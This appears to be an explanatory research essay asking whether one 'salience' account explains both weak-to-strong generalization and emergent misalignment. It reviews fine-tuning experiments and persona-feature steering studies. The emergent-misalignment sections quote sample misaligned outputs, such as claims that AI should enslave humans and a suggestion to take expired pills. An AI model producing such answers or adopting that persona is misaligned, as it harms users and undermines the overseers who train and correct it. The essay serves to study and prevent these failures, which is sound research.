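# Weak-to-strong generalization and emergent misalignment: one explanation or two?

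## Two surprising results of fine-tuning and the proposal to explain them together

Weak-to-strong generalization and emergent misalignment are both results of fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model a little further. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels performs better than the weaker model. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with security holes, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In both cases, the model learns something that the training examples do not spell out. One proposal is that both results occur because fine-tuning brings out a concept the model already represented strongly. Other explanations give the two results separate causes.

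### How further training changes a model

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting model is called a base model. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller dataset, aimed at a particular behaviour. Chat assistants, for example, are base models that developers have fine-tuned to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

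While a model processes a text, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on those activations without changing the model. If a probe can separate true statements from false ones, the activations carry information about truth. A latent concept is a property, such as truth, that a model represents internally in this way, whether or not its outputs reflect it.

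LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights, trains two thin matrices, and adds their product to an existing weight matrix. The rank is the inner dimension the two matrices share, and it limits how many independent directions the update can use. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-32 update has 262,144 trainable numbers and a rank-1 update has 8,192. Some experiments on emergent misalignment use a single rank-1 update, so the rank itself is a possible cause of the results discussed below.

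### A student that outperforms its supervisor

OpenAI researchers began the weak-to-strong experiments in 2023 because they worried about how people would oversee superhuman models. Developers align chat models largely by having people rate answers and reinforcing the highly rated ones. This stops working when raters can't check the output, as with a million lines of complicated code. Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger model in place of the superhuman one.

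The researchers first fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels and used it to label a new set of examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the strong student, on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels. They used the score of this version, the strong ceiling, to represent what the large model can do on the task with good supervision. All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

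To compare results across tasks, the team defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%. The student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points over its supervisor, so the PGR is 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0%, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 100%. Since PGR is a ratio, it is also 50% when the supervisor scores 60%, the student 61% and the ceiling 62%.

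Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different margins. On 22 language datasets, recast as two-way classification problems, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors. PGR rose with the size of the student and was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, in which the model has to produce the best first move, PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. But for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew, and with the smallest supervisors it was near zero. Reward modelling, a step in how developers align models, means predicting which of several chatbot replies a person would prefer. On this task PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

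Those figures come from plain fine-tuning. The team also tried adding a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or made results worse, when the two models were close in size.

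Plain fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce its labels, not to improve on them. With unlimited data, a student that fit the labels perfectly would also reproduce every mistake, for a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious why the improvement should happen at all. They also left open why the same family of models did so well on language tasks and so poorly on reward modelling, and an explanation needs to cover both results.

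### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main chat models, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asks for a simple piece of code, and the assistant replies with only code, which contains a security vulnerability, and gives no warning. For example, when a user asks for a function that copies a file, the assistant writes one that also gives every user of the machine permission to read, change and run the copy.

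The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests, as expected. Surprisingly, it also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person might try. It sometimes replied that AI should enslave humans, or suggested that the bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired pills. The team sampled many answers to each of eight selected questions, and about 20% were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Another copy of GPT-4o rated each answer for harm and for coherence so that the team could filter out gibberish.

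The 20% rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. On a longer list that the team had pre-registered, the rate was about 6%. A comparison model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests scored about 5% on that list, so the clear contrast between the insecure-code model and the others comes mainly from the eight selected questions. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a student project that used the 48 pre-registered questions on a small model, argues that the usual scoring judge also overcounts misalignment. For instance, a model fine-tuned on fiction may answer a serious question with a story, which the judge marks as misaligned even though the model is only repeating the kind of text it was trained on.

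Two controls narrow down the cause. In the first, fine-tuning on the same requests with secure code in reply produced no misalignment. In the second, called the educational control, the team kept the insecure replies unchanged but rewrote the users' messages to ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Broad misalignment disappeared from the main evaluation, though *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) says more cautiously that it "largely" disappeared. Either way, the insecure code cannot be the whole cause, because the educational model trained on the same code and stayed aligned. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intention behind the code also matters.

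Later work suggests that the effect is broader, but less consistent across models, than it first appeared. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the same group's follow-up in *Nature*, reported that the rate rose to about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. It also found the effect in a base model, so the effect does not depend on the safety training that commercial assistants receive. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports also produces the effect, at rates of up to 40%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently across repeated runs in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible.

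*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment.

### The shared salience explanation

In one experiment, a model performs better than the labels it was trained on. In the other, a model behaves worse than its developers intended, including on subjects well outside its training data. The shared salience explanation treats both results as the same phenomenon. Salience here means how easily a prompt, a linear probe or light training brings out a latent concept. The explanation has three premises.

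1. **The concept exists before fine-tuning.** In the weak-to-strong case it is the task itself, for example whether a film review is favourable. In the emergent misalignment case it is something like malice, or the character of a malicious speaker.
2. **The training data are consistent with the concept.** Most of the supervisor's labels are right, so they roughly follow the true distinction. Undisclosed security holes are what a malicious assistant would write.
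3. **Training moves the model toward the concept more readily than toward the literal training target.** The literal target is the supervisor's exact pattern of answers in the one case, and insecure code in reply to coding requests, with no change elsewhere, in the other.

Research on both weak-to-strong generalization and emergent misalignment supports the first premise. Burns and colleagues initially expected that a strong pretrained model would already have good representations of the relevant tasks, and that the supervisor would only have to elicit them. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested weak-to-strong generalization on hundreds of intermediate checkpoints from two families of open models. They found that the student fails to beat its supervisor early in pretraining but succeeds after a fairly sharp transition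 later on. In work on emergent misalignment, several groups have found directions in a model's activations that track what kind of speaker the model is portraying. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's researchers computed their directions from the pretrained model, before any narrow fine-tuning.

The second premise fits emergent misalignment better than it fits weak-to-strong generalization. Evans (2025), a co-author of the original paper, gave the argument in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*. Insecure code is improbable from an aligned assistant and more probable from a malicious one, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. Malice confined to coding would serve the training objective just as well. But every example shows bad behaviour, and none rewards the model for staying aligned elsewhere, so nothing in the training counteracts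 the general change. The educational control is consistent with this account, because insecure code isn't evidence of malice when a student asked for it.

Training on weak labels, unlike training on insecure code, penalizes the student for generalizing beyond the literal target. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, a student that does the task perfectly disagrees with 40% of its training labels, while a student that copies the supervisor disagrees with none. The training objective therefore favours copying, and the effect described in the third premise has to be strong enough to outweigh this. With insecure code, the objective is nearly neutral between the literal target and the broader one, so a small effect is enough.

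The third premise has direct evidence in the misalignment case. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. A summary of the same work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, adds that a narrowly misaligned model drifts to the general solution when researchers remove the penalty that kept it narrow and continue training. The summary leaves open how a general notion of evil forms in pretraining and why it becomes easier to learn.

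### Where the joint claim comes from

No paper appears to argue all of this as a single claim about both results, so the shared explanation combines separate proposals. For weak-to-strong generalization, Burns and colleagues offered salience as one intuition about when the effect might occur. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) turned that intuition into a theorem about small two-layer networks. The strong model starts with a low-dimensional subspace that contains the target feature, and training on weak labels finds the feature's direction within it. The proof assumes the first premise and derives something like the third.

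To explain emergent misalignment, a co-author of the original paper suggested in a comment on the announcement that models might have a universal representation of aligned and misaligned behaviour. Betley and colleagues later proposed that shared neural features drive many kinds of harmful behaviour, so promoting one such feature could cause broad misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies these features with personas, and *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar explanation based on character. As late as November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) sorted the existing accounts into three groups, based on a latent persona, the intent implied by the data, and the training process. All of these accounts address only emergent misalignment.

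Salience links the two results, but it is also the vaguest part of the claim. Burns and colleagues listed a good definition of salience among their open problems. Two years later, in slides on emergent misalignment, Soligo (2025) described the related idea of "concept significance" as still ill defined and said that the available metrics had not been validated for prediction. Without an agreed measure, the explanation becomes circular if a concept is called salient because fine-tuning brought it out.

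### What the rivals put in its place

Two rival explanations address weak-to-strong generalization. The first is based on overlap density, the share of training examples that contain both a pattern the weak model can use and one that only the strong model can use. The supervisor labels those examples correctly using the easy pattern, and the student learns the hard pattern from them. The student then succeeds on examples that contain only the hard pattern. The second is based on error structure, meaning which examples the supervisor gets wrong and how easily the student can learn to copy those mistakes. If the mistakes are hard to copy, the student learns mainly from the correct labels. Burns and colleagues raised this possibility alongside salience.

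One rival explanation for emergent misalignment is underfitting. If fine-tuning stops before the model fits the examples closely, the model would learn only a coarse pattern, making bad answers more likely in general and most likely on prompts that resemble the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, report that misalignment fades as prompts get further from the training examples, and they reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. The remaining rival explanation is that the weight updates are restricted. A low-rank LoRA update can change the weights in only a few directions, which may make it easier to learn a change that affects every prompt than a rule that applies only to code.

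All of these rival explanations are compatible with the first premise. Overlap density even requires something like it, since the overlap only helps if the strong model can use the hard pattern. The disagreement is mostly over the third premise, and whether the pull toward the broader concept comes from the concept's standing inside the model or from the data and the training procedure.

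## Salience as an explanation of weak-to-strong success

If salience explains weak-to-strong generalization, a strong student beats its supervisor because the task was already easy to elicit from the student before training on weak labels. This explanation is circular unless researchers measure salience by something other than the student's eventual success. Burns and colleagues tried several approaches and used "salience" in three senses as they did so.

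### Three meanings of salience

One sense of salience is promptability, which means the model does the task when a prompt asks for it. Another is linear readability, which means a linear probe can separate right answers from wrong ones. The third is how little the model has to change to show the behaviour. Burns and colleagues wrote that the desired behaviour should be natural to the model, so bringing it out shouldn't require changing the model much.

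A fact can be salient in one of these senses but not the other. If a model completes "Paris is located in" with "Europe", the fact is promptable, but a linear probe may still be unable to read the continent from the model's activations for "Paris". Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, measured both properties for 70 relations in 11 open models and then tested which one mattered for later learning. For the continent relation, they assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia, and fine-tuned the model on the animals for some places without revealing the rule. If the model builds on what it already represents about continents, it should give the crab for Munich after learning that Paris goes with the crab.

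Within each model, linear readability before fine-tuning correlated with accuracy on the held-out items at 0.87 to 0.92. Promptability correlated at 0.63 to 0.74, and at only 0.40 to 0.58 once the researchers controlled for readability. The models' mistakes also matched the probe's top guesses more often than they matched the answers the original model favoured when prompted. So it matters whether salience means readability or promptability, and readability was the better predictor in this experiment. However, all the training labels were correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether readability helps a student overcome a supervisor's mistakes.

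### Prompting and pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven of their language tasks. They tried a bare prompt and a prompt containing five worked examples, with correct labels for both the examples and the fine-tuning. Prompting worked poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models the five-example prompt did about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks. The team then replaced the correct labels in the prompt with a weak supervisor's labels. Accuracy fell, but the largest students still matched or beat students of the same size that were simply fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning with the added confidence term generally did better than both methods.

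For the largest models, then, a few flawed examples are enough to indicate the task. This fits the finding that PGR on language tasks rises with the size of the student. It also raises the question of how much the weak labels contribute. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats the same strong model without weak supervision. They object that the original paper compares the student with its supervisor rather than with the untuned model.

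The objection is slightly too broad, because Burns and colleagues reported prompting results for the seven language tasks and for chess. But the chess results support the objection. Some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model solved without fine-tuning. Such a student can still have a positive PGR, even though training on weak labels made it worse at chess.

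The abilities these tasks require may also be unusually easy to elicit. Burns and colleagues warn that many of the tasks probably appeared in the pretraining text in some form, such as questions and answers on online forums, a problem they call pretraining leakage. They think it highly likely that the text included simple science questions like those in one of their datasets, and it certainly included chess games between fairly strong players. The models had therefore already been trained on examples of human-level performance. Leakage would be one reason the tasks are salient, so it is consistent with the salience explanation. But it limits how far the results extend to abilities that nobody has demonstrated in writing, which is the case the researchers ultimately care about. They also conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning.

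They addressed the problem with an experiment on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the students were linear probes on frozen vision models called DINO, which had learned from images without labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of test images correctly. The student built on the larger DINO model reached 64.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 74.9%, so the PGR was about 42%. The PGR for the smaller DINO model was about 58%. Label leakage can't explain these gains. Promptability can't either, because DINO models can't be prompted for a class name. If salience explains them, it must be salience in the sense of linear readability.

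### Extra training on unlabelled text

Prompting and probing only measure salience. To test whether salience causes the improvement, researchers have to change how salient the task is and see what happens to the student. Burns and colleagues did this for reward modelling, the task on which plain fine-tuning recovered only about 10% of the gap. Their idea came from earlier work in which a model trained on online reviews, without sentiment labels, developed a strong internal representation of sentiment.

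Before training on weak labels, the student learned to predict the text of the conversations and candidate replies, ignoring which replies people had preferred. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20%, even though the strong ceiling received the same extra training. The figure appears to be in percentage points, because PGR reached 30 to 40% when training also stopped at the ideal moment, and ideal stopping alone adds only about 5 points.

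This is the paper's best evidence that salience before weak supervision affects the outcome, but it has two gaps. The researchers didn't measure whether human preferences became easier to read from the activations, so the rise in salience is an assumption. Some of the replies may also have come from people or stronger models, and the researchers acknowledge that such text can carry information about what a good reply looks like even without the rankings. They suggest repeating the experiment with only replies from weaker models.

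### Readability before and after training

The probe experiments measured how easily correct answers could be read from the strong model's activations on a subset of the language tasks. Linear probes trained on correct labels reached an average accuracy of 72%, while full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%, so the model's final activations did not represent most of the tasks in a fully linear form. After the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, a new probe trained on correct labels reached 78%. This closed 60% of the gap to full fine-tuning and was noticeably more accurate than the weakly supervised student's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations.

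The 78% measures salience after training, so it doesn't support the salience explanation, in which salience before training causes the gain. The initial 72% is the relevant measurement, but it is an average over tasks, so it can't show whether the more readable tasks went on to have higher PGRs. Readability could also have risen because the model learned from the weak labels, most of which were correct, a distinction that it had previously represented badly, and the 78% is equally consistent with both accounts.

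Another, more informative experiment in the paper's appendix used linear probes on frozen models as both supervisors and students, so training couldn't change how readable the task was. The students still beat their supervisors, in a pattern similar to full fine-tuning. So the gain doesn't require a rise in readability, and these students must have relied on information that was in the activations from the start. That fits prior salience, but it also fits the rival idea that a student does well when it can't easily copy its supervisor's mistakes.

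A probe can score well by memorizing which words go with which label, so researchers compare it with a control probe trained on random labels (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026). Even if a probe can read a concept, the model may not use it to make predictions. Researchers can test this by removing the relevant direction from the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

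The small-change sense of salience has less experimental support. If a small change to the weights brings out the task, and copying the supervisor's mistakes takes a larger one, then limiting the change should help. Burns and colleagues tried LoRA at various ranks, along with stronger penalties on the weights, and found no significant improvement over plain fine-tuning. They describe these experiments as preliminary and not fully tuned, so the result is only weak evidence against this version of the explanation.

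Yao and colleagues ran the closest test of prior readability, using 154 pretraining checkpoints from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. The tasks were to judge chatbot replies for helpfulness and for harmlessness. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, probe accuracy before weak supervision accounted for about 90% of the variation in the student's later accuracy. Across the experiments, probe accuracy predicted the student's later accuracy better than the usual pretraining loss did.

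However, the student was a linear classifier on a frozen model. Probe accuracy and student accuracy therefore both measure how well a linear classifier performs on the same activations, once with correct labels and once with weak ones, so some of the correlation follows from the setup. Both accuracies also tend to rise during pretraining, which could by itself make them correlate. Mehri and Schütze avoided both problems by fine-tuning all the weights and comparing different relations within one model, but they used correct labels. Repeating their experiment with weak labels would directly test the salience explanation.

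Salience can also favour the wrong concept. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that try to get accurate answers from a model without labels for the task at hand. On political statements, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the statement was true. The researchers inferred from this result that political leaning was the more salient feature, but that inference is circular without an independent measure of salience. They also point out that standard test datasets often contain no feature more salient than the truth. If the same holds for the language tasks in the weak-to-strong experiments, those tasks would be favourable cases for weak-to-strong generalization.

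At the other extreme, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task in which the "better" of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. A label-free method did no better than chance, since nothing in a model's concept of a good poem favors mentioning the sun. Salience is needed when there are no labels. It may matter less for a weak-to-strong student, which could learn the sun rule from its supervisor's labels.

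### Weak supervision as the transfer of a concept

Somerstep and colleagues turned the idea of a latent concept into a statistical model. They treat the untuned strong model as a mixture of $K$ concepts, each of which gives its own answers:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,\varphi(y;\,\beta_k^{\top}x,\,\sigma^2)$$

Here $\varphi$ is a normal distribution, the vector $\beta_k$ determines the average answer under concept $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the strong model's weight on that concept before any supervision. The desired concept is $k^*$. The weak supervisor uses this concept but applies it badly, with a vector $\beta^w$ in place of $\beta_{k^*}$.

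In the running example, the concept is talking like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in a particular film, the weak model, Falcon-7B, answers in a convincing pirate voice but wrongly names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. A good student would learn the pirate voice and still name the right actor.

The first result is unfavourable to plain fine-tuning. Suppose the student fits the weak labels while a penalty of strength $\eta$ holds it near the original model. Its expected squared error is then at least

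$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^2\epsilon_w^2+\left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^2\epsilon_s^2+\frac{\eta}{(1+\eta)^2}(1-\alpha_{k^*})(1-\beta_{k^*}^{\top}\beta^w)$$

where $\epsilon_w^2$ and $\epsilon_s^2$ are the squared biases of the supervisor and of the untuned strong model. With no penalty, only the supervisor's bias remains, and the student does no better than its supervisor. With a very large penalty, the student is just the untuned model. In between, the bound can fall below the supervisor's error, so a partial gain is possible. But it never reaches zero, however many weak labels there are.

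The researchers' alternative is to put $m$ weakly labelled examples into a prompt, have the strong model write new answers to $n$ other questions, and fine-tune on those answers. The examples shift the mixture toward whichever concept fits them best. Up to a constant factor, the expected error is then at most

$$\frac{d\sigma^2}{n}+\sum_{k\neq k^*}\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k^*}}\,e^{-m\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{(\beta_{k^*}^{\top}\beta^w)^2}{36\sigma^2}$$

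where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. Both terms shrink toward zero as $n$ and $m$ grow, even though every label in the prompt came from the weak model.

In this theory, salience is exactly $\alpha_{k^*}$, the prior weight on the desired concept. It matters less than one might expect. Lowering it from 50% to 1% makes the second term 99 times larger, but that term shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, so about $4.6/\rho$ more examples make up the difference. The theory does require the weight to be above zero, meaning that the strong model already contains the correct version of the concept.

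The theory also assumes that the concept vectors are perpendicular to one another and that the supervisor's vector overlaps with no concept except the desired one. This rules out a concept such as "answer as the weak supervisor would", so the theory assumes away the risk that the strong model learns to imitate its supervisor. If the strong model had such a concept, the weak labels would fit it better than they fit the desired concept, and more examples would make the model worse.

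The results broadly matched the theory. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked up the pirate voice when the researchers fine-tuned it directly on weak answers, but the content of its answers got much worse. Asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", one such model offered to instruct the user to find some. Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers gave it the voice with little or no loss of content. On two sets of mathematics problems, fine-tuning on rewritten answers improved on the untuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, but direct fine-tuning on weak answers did not, with any of the three supervisors. These strong models were already chat assistants, so the untuned baseline was much harder to beat than for the base models that Burns and colleagues used. Even so, this work supports salience as an explanation of prompting with weak labels, but gives little support to it as an explanation of plain fine-tuning.

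### A proof that weak labels can draw out a pretrained feature

Awano and Suzuki dealt with fine-tuning itself, in their theorem about two-layer networks. The network learns a reward, or score, which is a sum of contributions from $K$ tasks:

$$r^*(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_k^*(\theta_k^{\top}x)$$

Each task depends on the $d$-dimensional input $x$ only through its component along one direction, $\theta_k$. The student has to find the direction $\theta_\kappa$ for a single target task, $\kappa$.

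The proof makes three main assumptions. First, pretraining has already isolated a smaller subspace, of dimension $s$, that contains $\theta_\kappa$, and has produced a separate group of neurons whose weights lie almost entirely within it. Second, the weak supervisor's neurons already point almost exactly along $\theta_\kappa$. Third, nearly all the training inputs lie in the subspace, because the strong model generates them.

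At the start, the student's useful neurons are barely aligned with the target, with a cosine of around $s^{-1/2}$. The theorem states that after about $s^{3/2}$ training steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, a constant fraction of the target task's neurons satisfy

$$\theta_\kappa^{\top}\hat{w}_{\kappa,n}\ \ge\ 1-\tilde{\varepsilon},\qquad \tilde{\varepsilon}\approx s^{-1/2}$$

with high probability, where $\hat{w}_{\kappa,n}$ is the weight vector of neuron $n$ after training. It works because each step increases a neuron's alignment roughly in proportion to the alignment it already has, so a small initial advantage grows exponentially. In a simulation with $d=1024$ and $s=128$, neurons that started with an alignment of at least about 0.09 reached roughly 0.95 within 10,000 steps. The number of steps depends on $s$ and not on the much larger $d$, which is the precise sense in which pretraining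 helps.

The theorem supports the idea that weak labels can bring out a feature that pretraining has only partly located, but it doesn't show that the student beats its supervisor at the target task. The error $\tilde{\varepsilon}$ can't fall below the supervisor's errors, so the guarantee is never better than the supervisor's alignment. Awano and Suzuki count the student as superior because it also keeps its pretrained features for other tasks, which a specialized supervisor never had. PGR, however, measures only improvement on the task the supervisor labelled.

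The training procedure also differs from the original experiments, because the student learns from a nonlinear transformation of the weak labels rather than the labels themselves. The proof covers only reward functions that are symmetric around zero. Awano and Suzuki do suggest an explanation for the unlabelled-text experiment, which is that extra training on task-related text would concentrate the inputs in the right subspace, as the theorem requires. They add that it might also pull neurons for other tasks toward the target.

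### Gains without pretraining

A student can also beat its supervisor when it has no pretrained concept to bring out. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows this for networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the output weights. The student's only advantage is having more neurons. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) calculates the size of the gain under a standard Gaussian approximation. At best, the student's error is about the square of the supervisor's, so a supervisor error of 0.1 could become a student error on the order of 0.01.

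The student outperforms its supervisor because training stops early. It first learns the simple components of the supervisor's output, which contain most of the correct information, and only later the complex components, which contain many of its mistakes. If training continues indefinitely, the student's error will exactly match the supervisor's. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves a related result for networks that learn their own features, where the student can also beat its supervisor if training stops early. In experiments, the advantage often disappeared with longer training.

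A student beating its supervisor is therefore not, by itself, evidence of prior salience. A defender could call simple functions "salient" to a random network, but salience would then mean only ease of learning, and the explanation would no longer be about concepts from pretraining. Pretrained features also have limits. Medvedev and colleagues prove that in a broad class of models, including some with pretrained features, a student can't get close to zero error when its supervisor is only slightly better than chance.

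Yao and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, since in their theory a student without pretraining fails even with correct labels. Their result differs because they assume a limited number of examples and target functions that are especially hard to find from a random start. Their proof that a student can succeed requires pretraining to bring it within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the answer in the cases they calculated, although in simulations about 50 degrees was close enough.

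Their checkpoints are better evidence about language models than either set of assumptions. The Pythia student had nearly seven times as many parameters as its supervisor at every checkpoint, but it failed to outperform the supervisor through roughly the first 15. In those experiments, size alone wasn't enough, and the student needed something from pretraining. The checkpoints don't show whether it needed a salient representation of the particular task or just better features in general, because pretraining improves both at once.

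## Salience as an explanation of emergent misalignment

On the salience explanation, fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment by bringing out the concept of a kind of speaker, such as a reckless or malicious one. Tracking the writer's character helps a model predict text, because people's traits carry over from one subject to another. For example, someone who gives reckless medical advice is more likely than most people to give reckless financial advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice about one subject would then make the model more likely to portray a reckless speaker on every subject.

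*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* calls this the inference account, because the training examples serve as evidence about their author. The alternative is an accumulation account, in which each update changes weights that help with the narrow task, some of those weights also affect unrelated answers, and these side effects add up to broad misalignment. Unlike the accumulation account, the inference account predicts that the link between bad code and bad answers elsewhere exists before training starts. It also predicts that bad examples spread over several subjects do more damage than the same amount of bad data on one subject, because they are better evidence of a reckless author.

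### Persona features and steering

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) looks for a representation of the speaker with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, and researchers interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it most. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the base model underlying GPT-4o because they expected the important features to have formed in pretraining. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about one subject at a time. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

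The team compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning, using questions unrelated to the training data. One feature's activity rose notably more after training on incorrect answers than after training on correct ones. In pretraining text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or a fictional villain, so the team called it the "misaligned persona" feature.

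To test whether the feature causes misalignment, the team used steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Adding the feature's direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, although some were incoherent or ended abruptly. Subtracting it almost eliminated misalignment in the insecure-code model but worked less well on a model trained on bad legal information. OpenAI also found that the misalignment was easy to undo with more training, since 120 examples of secure code brought the insecure-code model's misalignment rate down to 0%.

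OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examines the 1,000 features whose activity fell most during fine-tuning. Many of the most influential ones relate to answering questions or giving advice. The feature that fell furthest is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a chat. Adding it back reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model without making the answers incoherent. But subtracting features of this kind from the original model often had only a limited effect. OpenAI concluded that misaligned persona features drive misalignment, while assistant features protect against it. The salience explanation therefore has to cover the weakening of the assistant persona as well as the strengthening of a misaligned one.

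The weakening raises the possibility that fine-tuning simply wears away a chat model's safety training. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. It measured how far fine-tuning moved each model back toward the base model and how far along a persona direction. The chat models all moved back toward the base model by a similar amount, whether the training code was secure or insecure. Only low-rank training on insecure code moved them toward the persona, and only those models became broadly misaligned, at a rate of about 3.4%. So a loss of safety training wasn't enough to cause misalignment. However, Drake and Eberstadt had derived the persona direction from models trained the same way, which makes the match weaker evidence.

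*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar changes in four open models from three families. Features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, while features related to refusals and the assistant's identity became less active. The researchers chose about 30 candidate features per model based on their descriptions, and about 20% of these caused misalignment when used for steering. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning.

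They also steered three of the models with random features from the 200 that had risen most. These produced average misalignment rates of 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen features. How much a feature rose during fine-tuning did not correlate with how well it worked for steering, so the size of the rise is a poor measure of the feature's role in misalignment.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the effective features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers based on the same content did. This may be because a bad answer from the assistant is evidence about the assistant's own character, unlike a story about a villain. The experiment can't confirm this, because the questions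 and answers differed from the documents in both format and authorship.

### A shared direction for different kinds of bad data

If different narrow datasets shift the same representation of the speaker, they should change a model's activations in similar ways. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reviews earlier experiments that support this. Researchers computed a direction from a misaligned version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by subtracting its average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned answers. Removing this direction at every layer reduced the misalignment rate from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models fine-tuned on other data with larger adapters reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

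A rank-1 LoRA adapter, which pushes activations in only one direction, complicates the idea of a single misalignment direction. In a model made misaligned by such an adapter, the adapter's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction calculated from the answers, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have cosines within about 0.014 of zero, so 0.04 is above chance but very small.

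The two directions have somewhat related effects. Removing the answer-based direction from the adapter's update reduced misalignment from 17% to 13%. The changes they produced also became more similar in later layers, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.42 by layer 40 of 48. Different weight changes may therefore lead to a similar internal state. This fits the salience explanation, but it means that a shared direction in the activations doesn't imply one in the weight updates.

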